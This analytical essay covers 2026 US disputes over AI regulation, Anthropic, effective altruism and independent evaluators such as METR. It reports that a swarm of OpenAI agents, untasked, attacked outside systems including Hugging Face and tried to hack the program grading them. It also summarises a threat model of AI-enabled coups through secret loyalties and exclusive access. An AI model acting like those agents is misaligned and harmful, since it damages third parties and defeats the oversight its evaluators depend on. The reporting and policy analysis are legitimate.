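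Anthropic had asked for the government to have the power to block releases, then objected when it blocked one. The company argued that the power belonged in a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", as quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026). Amodei had already set similar conditions before the order. But officials were apparently worried about a way around the safeguards of a model with dangerous cyber skills, and Amodei had wanted the power because of dangers of this kind. Since the department published no evidence, outsiders can't tell whether a fair regulator would have made the same decision.

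### From reporting to a worldwide halt

Mandatory reporting, the mildest of the proposals, became federal policy. In October 2023 President Biden used the Defense Production Act to make developers disclose how they trained and protected their largest models, along with the results of their safety tests. The rule applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Bloomberg Law's *Biden’s AI Order Taps Cold War Crisis Powers for Tech Oversight* (2023) names OpenAI, Microsoft and Google among the companies affected. People with EA ties probably had some influence on the rule, if Jason Matheny was right about RAND's role in the White House's plans.

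Republican officials and libertarian commentators questioned whether Biden could lawfully use the Act this way. One objection was that Congress wrote the Act to increase production, not to restrict it. LawAI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a July 2024 legal memo, found the objections weak but called Biden's use of the Act aggressive. Earlier governments had mostly used the same section for one-off surveys of defence industries, whereas Biden required continuing reports.

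Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. Thirteen months later, Hegseth threatened Anthropic under the same Act. Biden's reporting requirement rested on Title VII, but forcing a company to supply a product would rest most naturally on Title I, which covers government priority over goods and services. Biden's order therefore gave Hegseth no new authority, though it may have made applying a Korean War statute to AI companies seem more normal.

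Licences and export controls go further than reporting. In April 2023 Luke Muehlhauser, the Open Philanthropy official on Anthropic's board, published *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy*, a list of policies that he thought would reduce the risk of extinction. Muehlhauser (2023) suggested controlling the export "to anyone" of models above some level of ability or computing power. He also wanted limits on access through online interfaces, because a competitor could collect a large model's answers and use them to train a smaller one. The list also included a licence to develop frontier models, tracking of advanced chips, and a means of shutting down large computing clusters quickly.

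Muehlhauser stressed that these proposals were his own tentative opinions and that any of them might do harm. They still alarmed people who favour light regulation. The economist Tyler Cowen reprinted the list in Marginal Revolution's *Ideas for regulating AI safety* (2023) and objected that security features built into chips could amount to surveillance of everyone's computers. Licensing also had support outside effective altruism. CSIS notes that OpenAI advocated it for powerful models in 2023.

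The Center for AI Policy wrote the idea into a full bill. Its founder, Thomas Larsen, had done research at MIRI, which Open Philanthropy had funded. According to the center's *Release* (2024), the bill would create a federal agency to issue permits, monitor hardware and hold emergency powers. Zvi Mowshowitz's clause-by-clause review, *RTFB* (2024), explains that developers would need separate permits for hardware, training, deployment and possession of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). In an emergency lasting up to a year, the president could suspend permits, seize weights or halt frontier work altogether. Congress never enacted the bill.

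LawAI's memo comes closest to a guide to the powers the government used in 2026. LawAI grew out of the Legal Priorities Project, a research group with roots in effective altruism. The memo explains that an is-informed letter lets officials act at once, without the usual public rulemaking. It also discusses requiring federal contractors to promise not to deal with AI companies that ignore safety conditions. This idea resembles Hegseth's boycott, but LawAI had in mind written contract terms, while Hegseth simply announced his order on X.

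The memo was a survey, and its author warned that the executive should not normally create a licensing system without Congress. Officials had little need for the advice, since the Commerce Department had already sent the chipmaker Nvidia an is-informed letter in August 2022.

The most drastic proposals would take AI development away from private companies or stop it. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked for Sam Bankman-Fried's philanthropic fund and then OpenAI, argued that the US government would and should take charge of building superintelligence. Daniel Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, is more cautious about such schemes. Its *Early US policy priorities for AGI* criticizes people for discussing a new Manhattan Project without explaining how the country would enter one or later leave it.

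In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which Jaan Tallinn had co-founded, called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models and said governments should impose a moratorium if companies refused. Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI wanted an indefinite worldwide ban, enforced by air strikes on data centres if necessary.

| Proposal | Date | Nearest US measure in 2026 | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
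| Reporting above a computing threshold | October 2023 | None | Trump had revoked the rule |
| Export controls on frontier models | April 2023 | The June export order | The order named two models from one company |
| Permits to train and release models | April 2024 | The June export order | No new statute or published standard |
| Safety conditions on contractors' dealings | July 2024 | Hegseth's contractor boycott | The boycott had no legal basis or safety condition |
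| Emergency seizure of weights | April 2024 | The Defense Production Act threat | Hegseth wanted to use Claude more freely |
| State-run project | June 2024 | None | The Pentagon still bought from private developers |
| International halt | March 2023 | None | The administration wanted faster development |

Only the export order closely resembles something people with EA ties had requested, though Muehlhauser had suggested a rule that would apply to every model above a threshold.

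### Does fear of catastrophe invite tyranny?

An older argument is that people who fear the end of the world will accept almost any government that promises to prevent it. Critics' best example is "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019) by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose Oxford institute received large grants from Open Philanthropy.

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been beneficial or mixed, but a black ball is a technology that destroys the civilisation that discovers it, unless that civilisation takes extraordinary precautions. He asks what would have happened if anyone could make a nuclear weapon from ordinary materials. He hypothesises that continued technological progress will eventually make devastation extremely likely unless humanity leaves its present "semi-anarchic" condition. In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals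 from doing harm, the world can't reliably solve problems that need every country's cooperation, and some people want to destroy things.

If one person in ten million would use such a weapon on a city, a population of eight billion would include 800 such people. Police who stopped 99% of them would still miss eight. Bostrom concludes that safety might require extremely effective preventive policing, and global governance strong enough to restrain states. He imagines everyone wearing a device with cameras and microphones, with AI checking the recordings for signs of danger.

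He gave a reason for building this system but acknowledged that the dangers of despotism might outweigh that reason. He did not recommend that anyone build it now. He also warned about "turnkey totalitarianism", the risk of building such a system even if nobody intends to switch it on.

Peter Thiel, a co-founder of Palantir and an early donor to Yudkowsky's institute, thinks this remedy would be worse than the danger it is meant to prevent. In lectures and interviews he has described an Antichrist who rises to power by talking constantly about catastrophe and promising peace and safety. He told Ross Douthat of *The New York Times* in June 2025 that controlling dangerous AI would lead to a world government that monitors every computer. The argument can also be made without the theology. Under a world state, a company that disliked the rules could not move to another country, and no rival state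 could check the government if it turned tyrannical.

Thiel and Bostrom disagree about which danger is more likely and which would be harder to reverse, and neither has a way to measure this. Thiel's argument is weakest when he treats modest rules as steps towards a world state. Training a frontier model now takes enormous data centres and billions of dollars, so a government can inspect the few companies involved without monitoring everyone's computer. If the cost fell far enough for thousands of groups to train dangerous models, effective control would require much more intrusive surveillance, and Thiel's warning would be more convincing.

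Douthat objected that a ruler of this kind would want the very tools that Thiel's companies build. Palantir sells surveillance and military software.

The February measures against Anthropic don't fit Thiel's account well. Hegseth had played down the danger of imperfect alignment, so he was hardly exploiting fear of AI catastrophe. The June order fits better, because officials appear to have acted on a warning about a dangerous model.

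### Andreessen's meetings with Biden officials

After the 2024 election, Andreessen told the podcaster Joe Rogan that Biden officials had described to him in spring 2024 a plan for "full government control" of AI, exercised through a few large companies (two or three, according to Inside Analysis). In another interview, reported by UnHerd, he said political control of AI was "a thousand times more dangerous" than political control of social media because AI would become the control layer for everything else.

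His business partner Ben Horowitz had given a milder version that July. Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* (2026) quotes parts of a podcast in which they name the officials they had met, including White House chief of staff Jeff Zients and Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo. In it, Horowitz complained that the White House thought startups would not matter and that only a few companies would be able to deploy large models.

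That is a forecast about cost, which is different from a plan to forbid competition. An official who says there will be only three companies might mean either. There is no public transcript of the meetings, and the claim that officials had such a plan is based only on what the investors have said.

Biden's policies give the stronger version little support. His reporting rule did not require developers to get a licence, and in July 2024 his Commerce Department advised against restricting open-weight models for the time being. But his administration moved towards more control in January 2025, when it issued export rules that covered the weights of the most advanced closed models. According to Just Security, Trump's Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rules because they "would have stifled American innovation".

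Techdirt turns the hypocrisy charge back on Andreessen and Horowitz, who had backed Trump partly to keep the government out of AI. In the 2024 podcast, Horowitz said the government should regulate once "things start happening" that need it. Amodei gave much the same reason for waiting until 2026, so he and Horowitz disagree mainly about whether regulation is needed yet.

### Warnings about AI-enabled coups

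Other EA-linked researchers worried about what governments might do with AI. Tom Davidson, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, published "AI-Enabled Coups" in April 2025 with Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. They wrote it for Forethought, the research organisation where William MacAskill works.

A would-be dictator has always needed soldiers, officials and engineers, any of whom might refuse to help. AI that can do their jobs removes this obstacle. Davidson and his co-authors describe three ways someone could use AI to seize power. A leader could command a workforce of AI systems loyal to him personally, someone could build a secret loyalty into systems that others trust, or a small group could get exclusive access to the most capable models. The plotters might be heads of state or the executives of an AI company. Their suggested precautions include training AI to refuse to help with illegal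 seizures of power, auditing models for hidden loyalties and giving several institutions access to advanced systems.

Some of these precautions conflict with other proposals from the same movement. A state-run project would give very few people control of the best models, and Hadshar and Davidson leaned against merging Western AI development into one project partly for this reason. Strict licensing could have a similar effect if only two or three companies qualified. Andreessen was therefore wrong to treat everyone who fears AI catastrophe as united in favour of government control.

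Amodei tried to combine the two concerns in his June essay, writing that AI "cannot safely be fully entrusted to either governments or companies". He suggested giving courts an off switch for autonomous weapons and banning the domestic use of fully autonomous ones. He also thought anyone facing government action should have access to AI at least as capable as the government's own.

### When the power changes hands

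A general rule is different from punishing one company, but a statute written as a general rule may still be used to punish one. Hegseth avoided the advance notice that Section 4713 normally requires by invoking its exception for urgent cases, and he won in the D.C. Circuit. A licensing law would probably have an emergency exception too, because its supporters fear emergencies most, and a hostile official could try to use it the same way.

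Mowshowitz raised this problem in 2024. The Center for AI Policy's bill let officials consider an applicant's reputation when deciding on a permit, and he warned that they could refuse a company that annoyed them, such as one of Elon Musk's. He wrote that one had to regulate "with the government we have, not the one we wish we had". But he also thought a president needed some way to stop an AI system that posed an imminent threat, and he could think of no good alternative to emergency powers. Jason Green-Lowe, the Center's director, defended those powers in his *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine*, pointing out that they would lapse after two months without presidential approval. That limit restrains an overzealous agency, but it would not stop a president with a grudge from approving the powers.

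The proposals therefore carry very different risks. A reporting rule with a fixed computing threshold gives a hostile administration little besides information. If a permit depends on an official's opinion of the company, the administration can use it to punish companies it dislikes, and it could do more harm with a power to seize model weights. People who asked for these stronger powers without saying how to restrain a vindictive president were careless, even if they were not hypocrites. Muehlhauser's short list includes no such restraint, though he admitted that none of his ideas was ready to implement.

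However, refusing to pass a new law would not have protected Anthropic, because the designations, the Defense Production Act threat and the export order all relied on statutes from before ChatGPT. LawAI described the June order as a "de facto licensing regime" and argued that it made federal legislation urgent.

The practice soon spread to OpenAI, Anthropic's largest rival. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) reports that the administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, starting with approved organisations, and describes a pattern of oversight through existing powers and informal requests. OpenAI agreed, and officials cleared a broad launch in July. The Center for American Progress doubts that OpenAI's agreement was voluntary, since the company had just seen what happened to Anthropic.

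A statute could improve on this arrangement if it set the same published tests for every developer and required a court to approve any order to stop a release. It would also have to prevent officials from bypassing the court with an older power, such as the is-informed letter. Anthropic's leaked October draft included such a limit.

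## Why did US officials campaign against effective altruism, and did it work?

In June 2026 the Trump administration halted two of Anthropic's models, apparently because officials worried about the models' safety. The heads of several large AI companies then publicly asked for AI development to slow down. By mid-September President Trump was calling AI catastrophe a hoax, and the Pentagon was attacking effective altruism by name.

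### The call to slow down

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had left Anthropic early that September, warned that the people building AI sincerely think it might kill everyone before the decade ends, according to Raw Story's *Existential threat divides White House* (2026). The warning spread quickly in Washington. David Sacks and his co-hosts on the podcast *All-In* suggested that the alarm was a coordinated "psyop" and linked it to the coming elections and the growing threat from open-source AI, as Basu (2026) reports in *I am the Hoax Buster*. Trump's allies made this suggestion before Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, joined the argument.

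Amodei did so on Saturday 12 September. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside computer systems, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had told the agents to attack these targets, which were unrelated to their task. The agents also tried to hack the program grading them.

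Amodei conceded that the incident hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage. He worried that a more capable swarm with equally bad goals might take over the internet within 6 to 12 months by hijacking huge numbers of computers, and he put the possible damage at hundreds of billions of dollars. This was his personal forecast, and outsiders can't check it as they can the incident.

He proposed three steps:

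1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access. The evaluators check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as the finished models.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the speed of progress. This needs government support, partly because competitors who agree to hold back a product may break antitrust law.
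3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while recognising how hard it is to verify that the other side is complying.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for its rivals. Amodei did not want to stop training models. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models then were too simple to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. He believed researchers could learn much more from current models, so an extra year or two would now be useful.

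Over the weekend, the idea won support from Anthropic's competitors. *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) describes a call that was gaining traction among company leaders. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft all posted in favour of outside evaluators, though none of them is usually thought of as an effective altruist.

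Others suspected Amodei's motives without doubting the danger. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes AI riskier but objects to letting the industry police itself. He observes that Anthropic was winning the AI race when Amodei proposed slowing it, and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Slowing every company would tend to protect the leader. This is a good objection to letting companies set the limit, but it applies less to the first step, which lets outsiders see Anthropic's mistakes and does not slow its rivals.

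### Trump's posts and the Pentagon's slogan

Trump first responded on Sunday in Ireland, where he called people who wanted to slow AI a negative force. On Monday 14 September he wrote a series of posts on Truth Social. Stan (2026), in *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears*, reports that Trump dismissed the idea of AI "destroying Humanity" as a hoax and compared it to the Russia investigation and his two impeachments. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He also accused Democrats of stoking the panic and mocked Amodei as a "perfect little angel".

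Trump also asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy", and concluded that there was a "sick conspiracy" against America. But Sacks, on Trump's own side, had argued for a year that Anthropic wanted regulation because it would profit from it. If strong rules would instead ruin the company, its request for them is evidence that Amodei means what he says.

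Later that day Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, interrupted a live interview at the *All-In* conference in Los Angeles to take a call from President Trump, who told the audience over speakerphone that "the robots will not be taking over".

The attack on effective altruism came from the Pentagon. That Monday, the X account of its chief technology officer, Emil Michael, who had negotiated with Anthropic in the winter, posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". A few hours later, it shared his Fox News interview about a "dystopian" ideology. Forlini adds that he also called the ideology "dangerous". In *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign*, Gold (2026) attributes the wider effort to the administration, says it cast effective altruists as the enemy, and illustrates it with an image from Michael's official account.

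The slogan came from Michael's office, and he had a reason to present the other side as ideologues, whatever he thought of their philosophy. He was defending the Pentagon in a lawsuit about his own conduct, and the D.C. Circuit was due to rule within weeks. But he had worried about the influence of Anthropic's culture on Claude since March, so he did not invent his hostility in September.

By Tuesday, Vice President JD Vance and Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House, had backed Trump, while Democrats called on Congress to act.

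### A memo written for the president

The following week a memo against effective altruism circulated inside the White House. Curi and Caputo, who obtained it, report that a political adviser to Trump who doesn't work there drafted it with Trump in mind. In it, the adviser claims that the movement "built the AI-doom pipeline" and puts "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families, future hypothetical people over the living".

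Some of this is a hostile description of what effective altruists do believe. Many of them value a foreigner's life as much as a fellow citizen's, which is why they buy bed nets for African children, and some work on shrimp welfare. A politician who believes a government owes more to its own citizens genuinely disagrees with them. But that duty doesn't prevent private donors from helping people abroad, and it has no bearing on whether an AI system might escape control.

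The memo is less accurate about Amodei. It names him and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, among the people who "built the network", and calls their connections "The Anthropic knot". He gave early support to GiveWell and signed the movement's best-known pledge, but Oxford philosophers founded the organisation behind it. The memo also lists abortion, veganism and civil rights for "digital minds" without directly connecting any of them to him.

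Sources told Curi and Caputo that Trump's surrogates saw Amodei as an easy foil in the midterm campaign because of his politics and his focus on safety, and that White House officials thought Anthropic employed too many Democrats and veterans of the Biden administration. Months earlier, when Anthropic staff asked about a meeting with the president, officials advised against it because, as one put it, "Dario's a little too weird".

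The movement had critics among Democrats as well as Republicans. One Democratic donor told the same reporters that effective altruists' beliefs were "crazy" and "dangerous". The donor had invested in an AI company, so the remark may have reflected financial interest as well as conviction. Anthropic distanced itself from the movement. Amanda Askell, who helps write Claude's constitution, said effective altruism was "not a theme of the organization".

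### Is METR independent of Anthropic?

Amodei had named one possible evaluator in his essay, the non-profit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research). It measures what AI agents can do on a computer and studies whether developers are likely to lose control of them. Within days, METR had become a target too.

The *New York Post* led the attack on 15 September with *Meet Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s handpicked super-woke globalists* (Barrabi, 2026), which traced METR's roots to key figures in effective altruism and mocked its staff as "woke elitists". A week later, *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (Foundation for Freedom Online, 2026), from a group that campaigns against online censorship, compared safety evaluators to the experts who had advised social media companies on disinformation. It also objected that METR's chief executive had advocated open borders, and that METR works with the RAND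 Corporation, which gets over half its money from the federal government.

METR does have ties to effective altruism. It grew out of the Alignment Research Center, whose founder, Paul Christiano, used to advise Open Philanthropy. Ajeya Cotra, a member of METR's technical staff, used to work at Open Philanthropy. METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, has posted about its work on the EA Forum. METR also says on its website that humanity could lose control of AI systems, which is the movement's central worry about AI.

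None of this shows that METR would be too lenient with Anthropic. Someone who fears AI catastrophe might well be harsher on a developer than a neutral inspector, and views on immigration have no obvious effect on measuring what a model can do. The charge of leniency has to be based on money, friendship or power.

Bass (2026), a commentator on X, alleged that Dustin Moskovitz had put Anthropic shares into his foundation, Good Ventures, and that their value had grown from $500 million to more than $7.7 billion in about 16 months. Bass reasoned that because Good Ventures funds much of the AI safety field, the funders of the evaluator METR would suffer if Anthropic failed. He concluded that METR was "on Anthropic's payroll".

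METR's account of its finances contradicts that conclusion. METR says it accepts no funding from AI companies and refuses donations made by, or at the direction of, employees of frontier developers. The funders it names include the Audacious Project, the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation and the British government's AI Security Institute. It doesn't name Good Ventures or Coefficient Giving, though it says it has "many others".

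A weaker version of Bass's argument still holds. METR's list of funding sources includes Schmidt Sciences, which Eric Schmidt co-founded, and grants recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Jaan Tallinn largely finances. Both men invested in Anthropic's first large funding round. They are two of many sources, and neither employs METR's staff, but an evaluator that wanted to remove all doubt would replace their money.

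A better case against METR came from outside the administration's circle. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre which also houses some of those employees. Gyges points out that the accounting profession would usually consider auditors conflicted if they had lived with or dated the people they were auditing.

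Gyges also thinks METR has too few people and too little power. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside banks. But a bank can't remove its supervisor, whereas Anthropic can withdraw METR's access whenever it likes. An evaluator in that position may hesitate to publish a finding that would make it lose access, even if its staff have no friends at the company.

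More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations had set out what they would consider adequate in AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter of 18 September. Anthropic announced on 15 October that METR's team had started work. The arrangement satisfies some of the letter's conditions better than others:

| Condition in the letter | METR at Anthropic |
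|---|---|
| No frontier developer owns or governs the evaluator | Met |
| No reward depends on the findings | No sign of one |
| No other significant commercial business with developers | Mostly met, though developers give METR large amounts of free model use |
| The evaluator discloses and reduces conflicts of interest | Disclosed, but the social ties remain |
| The evaluator has full editorial control | Limited by Anthropic's power over redactions |
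| The developer embeds several evaluators | Under way |

The redactions are the most serious shortfall. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* reports that Anthropic kept the right to require cuts to certain sensitive findings. Some cuts are reasonable, because a report that explains how to defeat a model's safeguards could help criminals, but readers can't tell whether a given cut protects the public or the company.

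According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company was also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity group, and Accenture, a consultancy, and was in talks with Hugging Face. Accenture has a large commercial partnership with Anthropic, which is a clearer conflict of interest than anything in METR's accounts. METR's critics had focused on ideology and on money two or three steps removed from Anthropic, but a direct business relationship is easier to prove and would concern an auditor more.

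### China, regulation and share prices

The administration said it opposed a slowdown because of the race with China. According to Scribner, officials think the view of AI safety associated with effective altruism would leave America behind. Trump claimed that Chinese leader Xi Jinping had recently promised not to obstruct AI, but Stan notes that Trump didn't say where Xi had made this promise.

If American developers are nine months ahead and agree to take an extra year over their next models, Chinese developers who keep going at the same speed will finish three months ahead of them. The year or two Amodei hoped for could therefore erase the American lead unless China also slowed down or something held it back. He relied on limits on chip exports to hold China back. Someone who doubts that those limits work, or that China would keep an agreement, has a good reason to reject his second step.

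The argument doesn't apply to his first step, because evaluators based at Anthropic wouldn't necessarily delay a model by a year, and they could help catch Chinese spies as well as faulty software. Competition with China also doesn't explain why a political adviser wrote about shrimp.

Reporters suggested other motives. Forlini thinks the administration wanted to prevent legislation and feared that a slowdown could cause a fall in the stock market, which AI companies had driven up. Semafor's *Trump is betting his presidency on AI. Can he sell it?* reported an official's account from December 2025 that Trump took more interest in AI once he saw the size of the investments. A large car company might promise $5 billion or $10 billion, while the big AI companies could raise and spend many times as much. Many in the administration credited AI with nearly all of the country's economic growth.

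A president may legitimately care about growth, so this motive doesn't make the campaign dishonest. But it would have given the administration a reason to attack any prominent person who wanted a slowdown, with or without EA ties. Basu thinks Trump had also come to see the boom as his own achievement, and the warnings as an attempt to deny him his place in history.

The people advising Trump had a stake in the outcome too. Sacks co-chaired the president's science council, whose members included the investor Marc Andreessen and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg. *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda* (Basu, 2026) describes an earlier success for this group. In May, Anthropic's Mythos model had alarmed the White House enough that it considered a 90-day review of frontier models before release. Trump weakened the plan after Sacks and industry leaders warned that three months was an eternity in AI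 development. A White House spokesman, Kush Desai, replied that Trump listens to many experts and that his openness to technology leaders had widened America's lead.

The evidence is stronger for some motives than for others. Trump has stated his concern about China on the record, but the financial motives are mostly reporters' inferences. The evidence for an electoral motive is stronger than either Forlini or Basu needed for their arguments, because Curi and Caputo had the memo and sources who explained how Trump's allies meant to use Amodei. The motives can also reinforce one another. An official who sincerely fears losing to China can also gain politically by opposing the people asking for delay, because they are unpopular with his party.

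### The accord and the change of tone

Trump's cabinet was divided over regulation before the campaign began. Raw Story, summarising a report in *The Atlantic*, says Susie Wiles, the chief of staff, and Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, were among those open to it. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wanted the government to stay out of the way.

On 29 September, fifteen days after the "hoax" posts, Trump invited the heads of the AI companies to the White House to sign an agreement on safety. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page text calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the industry's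 "tremendous self-policing".

Amodei told reporters the accord was "a start". Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" thanks to Trump's leadership. Both had some reason to be pleased. The accord endorsed the first of Amodei's three steps two weeks after Trump's allies had ridiculed it, but it imposed no penalties and mentioned legislation only vaguely, as future "laws or regulations". Karpf's complaint that the industry would be policing itself applies fully to the accord.

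The campaign had therefore not stopped Trump from dealing with Amodei or adopting one of his ideas. But the White House had not necessarily changed its mind about effective altruism. Basu connects the accord with the most alarming run of AI safety failures so far, and *The New York Times* reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models hacked outside systems. Trump could respond to hacking without accepting the movement's claims about extinction.

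Five days later, on 4 October, Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Carter (2026) reports in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* that the director of national intelligence would lead it and that Vance and Bessent would take part. Chamath Palihapitiya, one of Sacks's co-hosts, had been mentioned for a new job as AI czar. That Trump chose an intelligence chief and included a treasury secretary who was open to regulation suggests that the White House had begun to treat AI as a security problem as well as an investment boom.

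The language softened further in November. Trump said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they didn't leave the country far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). But on 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", as Bloomberg reports in *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026), while conceding that AI has "bad elements" that need careful management. He had moved from denying the danger to rejecting strict rules, a more defensible position that leaves room for light ones.

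That month, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) credited the accord with advocating steps like his first one and applauded the White House for agreeing with China on a hotline for reporting AI incidents. The agreement had been reached in September, during a Chinese state visit. A hotline is far short of a joint slowdown, but it shows that the administration thought some cooperation with China was possible while its officials attacked people who asked for more.

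His second step had made the least progress. Amodei now wanted legislation built on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing of the frontier. He still opposed a complete halt to AI development. Officials had failed to silence him, if that was their aim. Such limits had so far stayed out of federal law, which may have been what officials mainly wanted, but Congress was slow to regulate technology companies before September and might have done no more without their campaign.

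### Money in the midterm elections

The attacks coincided with an expensive election campaign, with AI companies and investors on both sides. The largest committee opposed to strict regulation was Leading the Future. In May the WIRED report *A Dark-Money Campaign Is Paying Influencers* put its contributions and commitments at $140 million, with $51 million available to spend as of April. Its supporters include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of Palantir. Sacks had also endorsed a separately reported operation, worth more than $100 million, to support Trump's AI agenda and punish candidates who favoured tougher rules.

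Public First Action, to which Anthropic had given $20 million in February, was on the other side. In July the group announced a $15 million project to win Republicans and conservatives over to AI safeguards, according to *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). Leading the Future's total was seven times Anthropic's donation, so election spending doesn't fit the picture of a rich movement outspending its opponents.

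Leading the Future talked more about "doomers" than about effective altruism. A spokesman told WIRED that "dark money doomer groups" had spent millions on misinformation. WIRED found that the committee's own non-profit arm, Build American AI, had run an undisclosed campaign to cultivate left-leaning influencers through intermediaries. The Tech Oversight Project, a group hostile to large technology companies, highlighted this finding in its press release *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network* (2026).

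Right-wing influencers also spread the attack on doomers. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, published on 16 November, identified more than 80 people on X who had probably been paid to promote articles favourable to the industry, some of them aimed at "AI doomers". One post disclosed that it was an advertisement and mentioned Build American AI. Other campaigns were connected to Innovation Council Action, a group linked to a Trump AI adviser. Most of the posts carried no disclosure, so the payments are probable rather than confirmed, and Model Republic belongs to an organisation that campaigns against AI companies. If the finding is right, some of the apparent popular anger at doomers was advertising. Sacks had already accused the other side of buying opinion.

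Opponents used AI safety's EA origins most directly against conservatives who wanted AI rules. Amy Kremer, a longtime Trump supporter, ran a campaign called Humans First that asked for careful regulation. In May, the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026) asked whether she was the "witting or unwitting" face of a movement that effective altruists had launched. Like the White House memo, the question links AI safety to left-wing philosophers, which gives Republicans a reason to distrust it even when another Republican is making the case.

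Leading the Future's first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator seeking the Democratic nomination for a seat in Congress. The committee opposed him over the state's RAISE Act, which he had written and sponsored. The primary was in June, three months before the Pentagon's slogan, so we can't use its result to judge whether the September attacks influenced voters.

The November elections are also a poor test, because candidates backed by the AI committees can win or lose over issues such as prices or immigration. Committees also often back candidates who are likely to win anyway, so their win records overstate their influence. Isolating the effect of the EA label would require comparing similar districts where voters did and did not see the attack.

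### What the polls can show

Forlini observed on 23 September that public hostility to AI seemed to have grown since the campaign began, and cited the *Politico* poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. If that figure was an increase, the campaign might have backfired by drawing attention to the idea it was meant to discredit.

Other surveys from the same weeks found similar levels of worry. In a September poll by Quinnipiac University, 73% of respondents were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, according to Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026). AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, published on 8 October, found that 64% of adults thought AI was developing too fast and 8% thought it was developing too slowly.

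Quinnipiac's wording makes people more likely to say yes than *Politico*'s, because a person can be somewhat concerned about an outcome and still think the risk is small. The ten-point gap between the two polls therefore doesn't mean that fear rose or fell by that much. AP-NORC asked about speed, and a respondent might want slower development because of lost jobs or electricity bills without thinking about extinction.

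Earlier polling makes a sudden jump look less likely, and the public may have been about this worried for three years. In May 2023, a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,415 adults found that 61% thought AI could threaten civilisation. The wording differs from *Politico*'s, but a two-point difference wouldn't establish much even if the questions were identical. A typical poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three points, and the difference between two such polls has a margin of a little over four.

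A measured rise in worry would still have an uncertain cause. Trump's posts and the Pentagon's slogan appeared in the same few weeks that Americans heard about Coxon's resignation, AI agents that hacked outside companies, and a call for restraint from the people who build AI. Someone who became more worried in September might have been reacting to any of these, and most people had probably never seen the slogan.

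Researchers could separate these causes with an experiment. They would show the Pentagon's posts to a random half of a large group and something unrelated to the other half, then ask both halves about AI. They would need to ask Republicans in particular, who were the most likely to trust the message.

Basu reports that staff at AI companies fear warnings of catastrophe will come to sound like opposition to Trump, and that Republicans will then reject them out of loyalty. In early October, at least, majorities of both parties still said in the AP-NORC poll that AI was developing too fast.

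## Does government pressure follow effective altruist ties?

Huamani (2026) reports in *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* that OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon hours after the government punished Anthropic on 27 February 2026. Comparing the two companies is the closest thing to an experiment in the dispute, because they sell similar models, wanted the same customer and said they opposed the same two military uses, but Anthropic is much closer to effective altruism.

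OpenAI used to have strong EA ties, through Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant and the board that dismissed Sam Altman in 2023. According to Forlini, many effective altruists have gone to work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but OpenAI's present leaders have much weaker ties to the movement than the Amodeis do.

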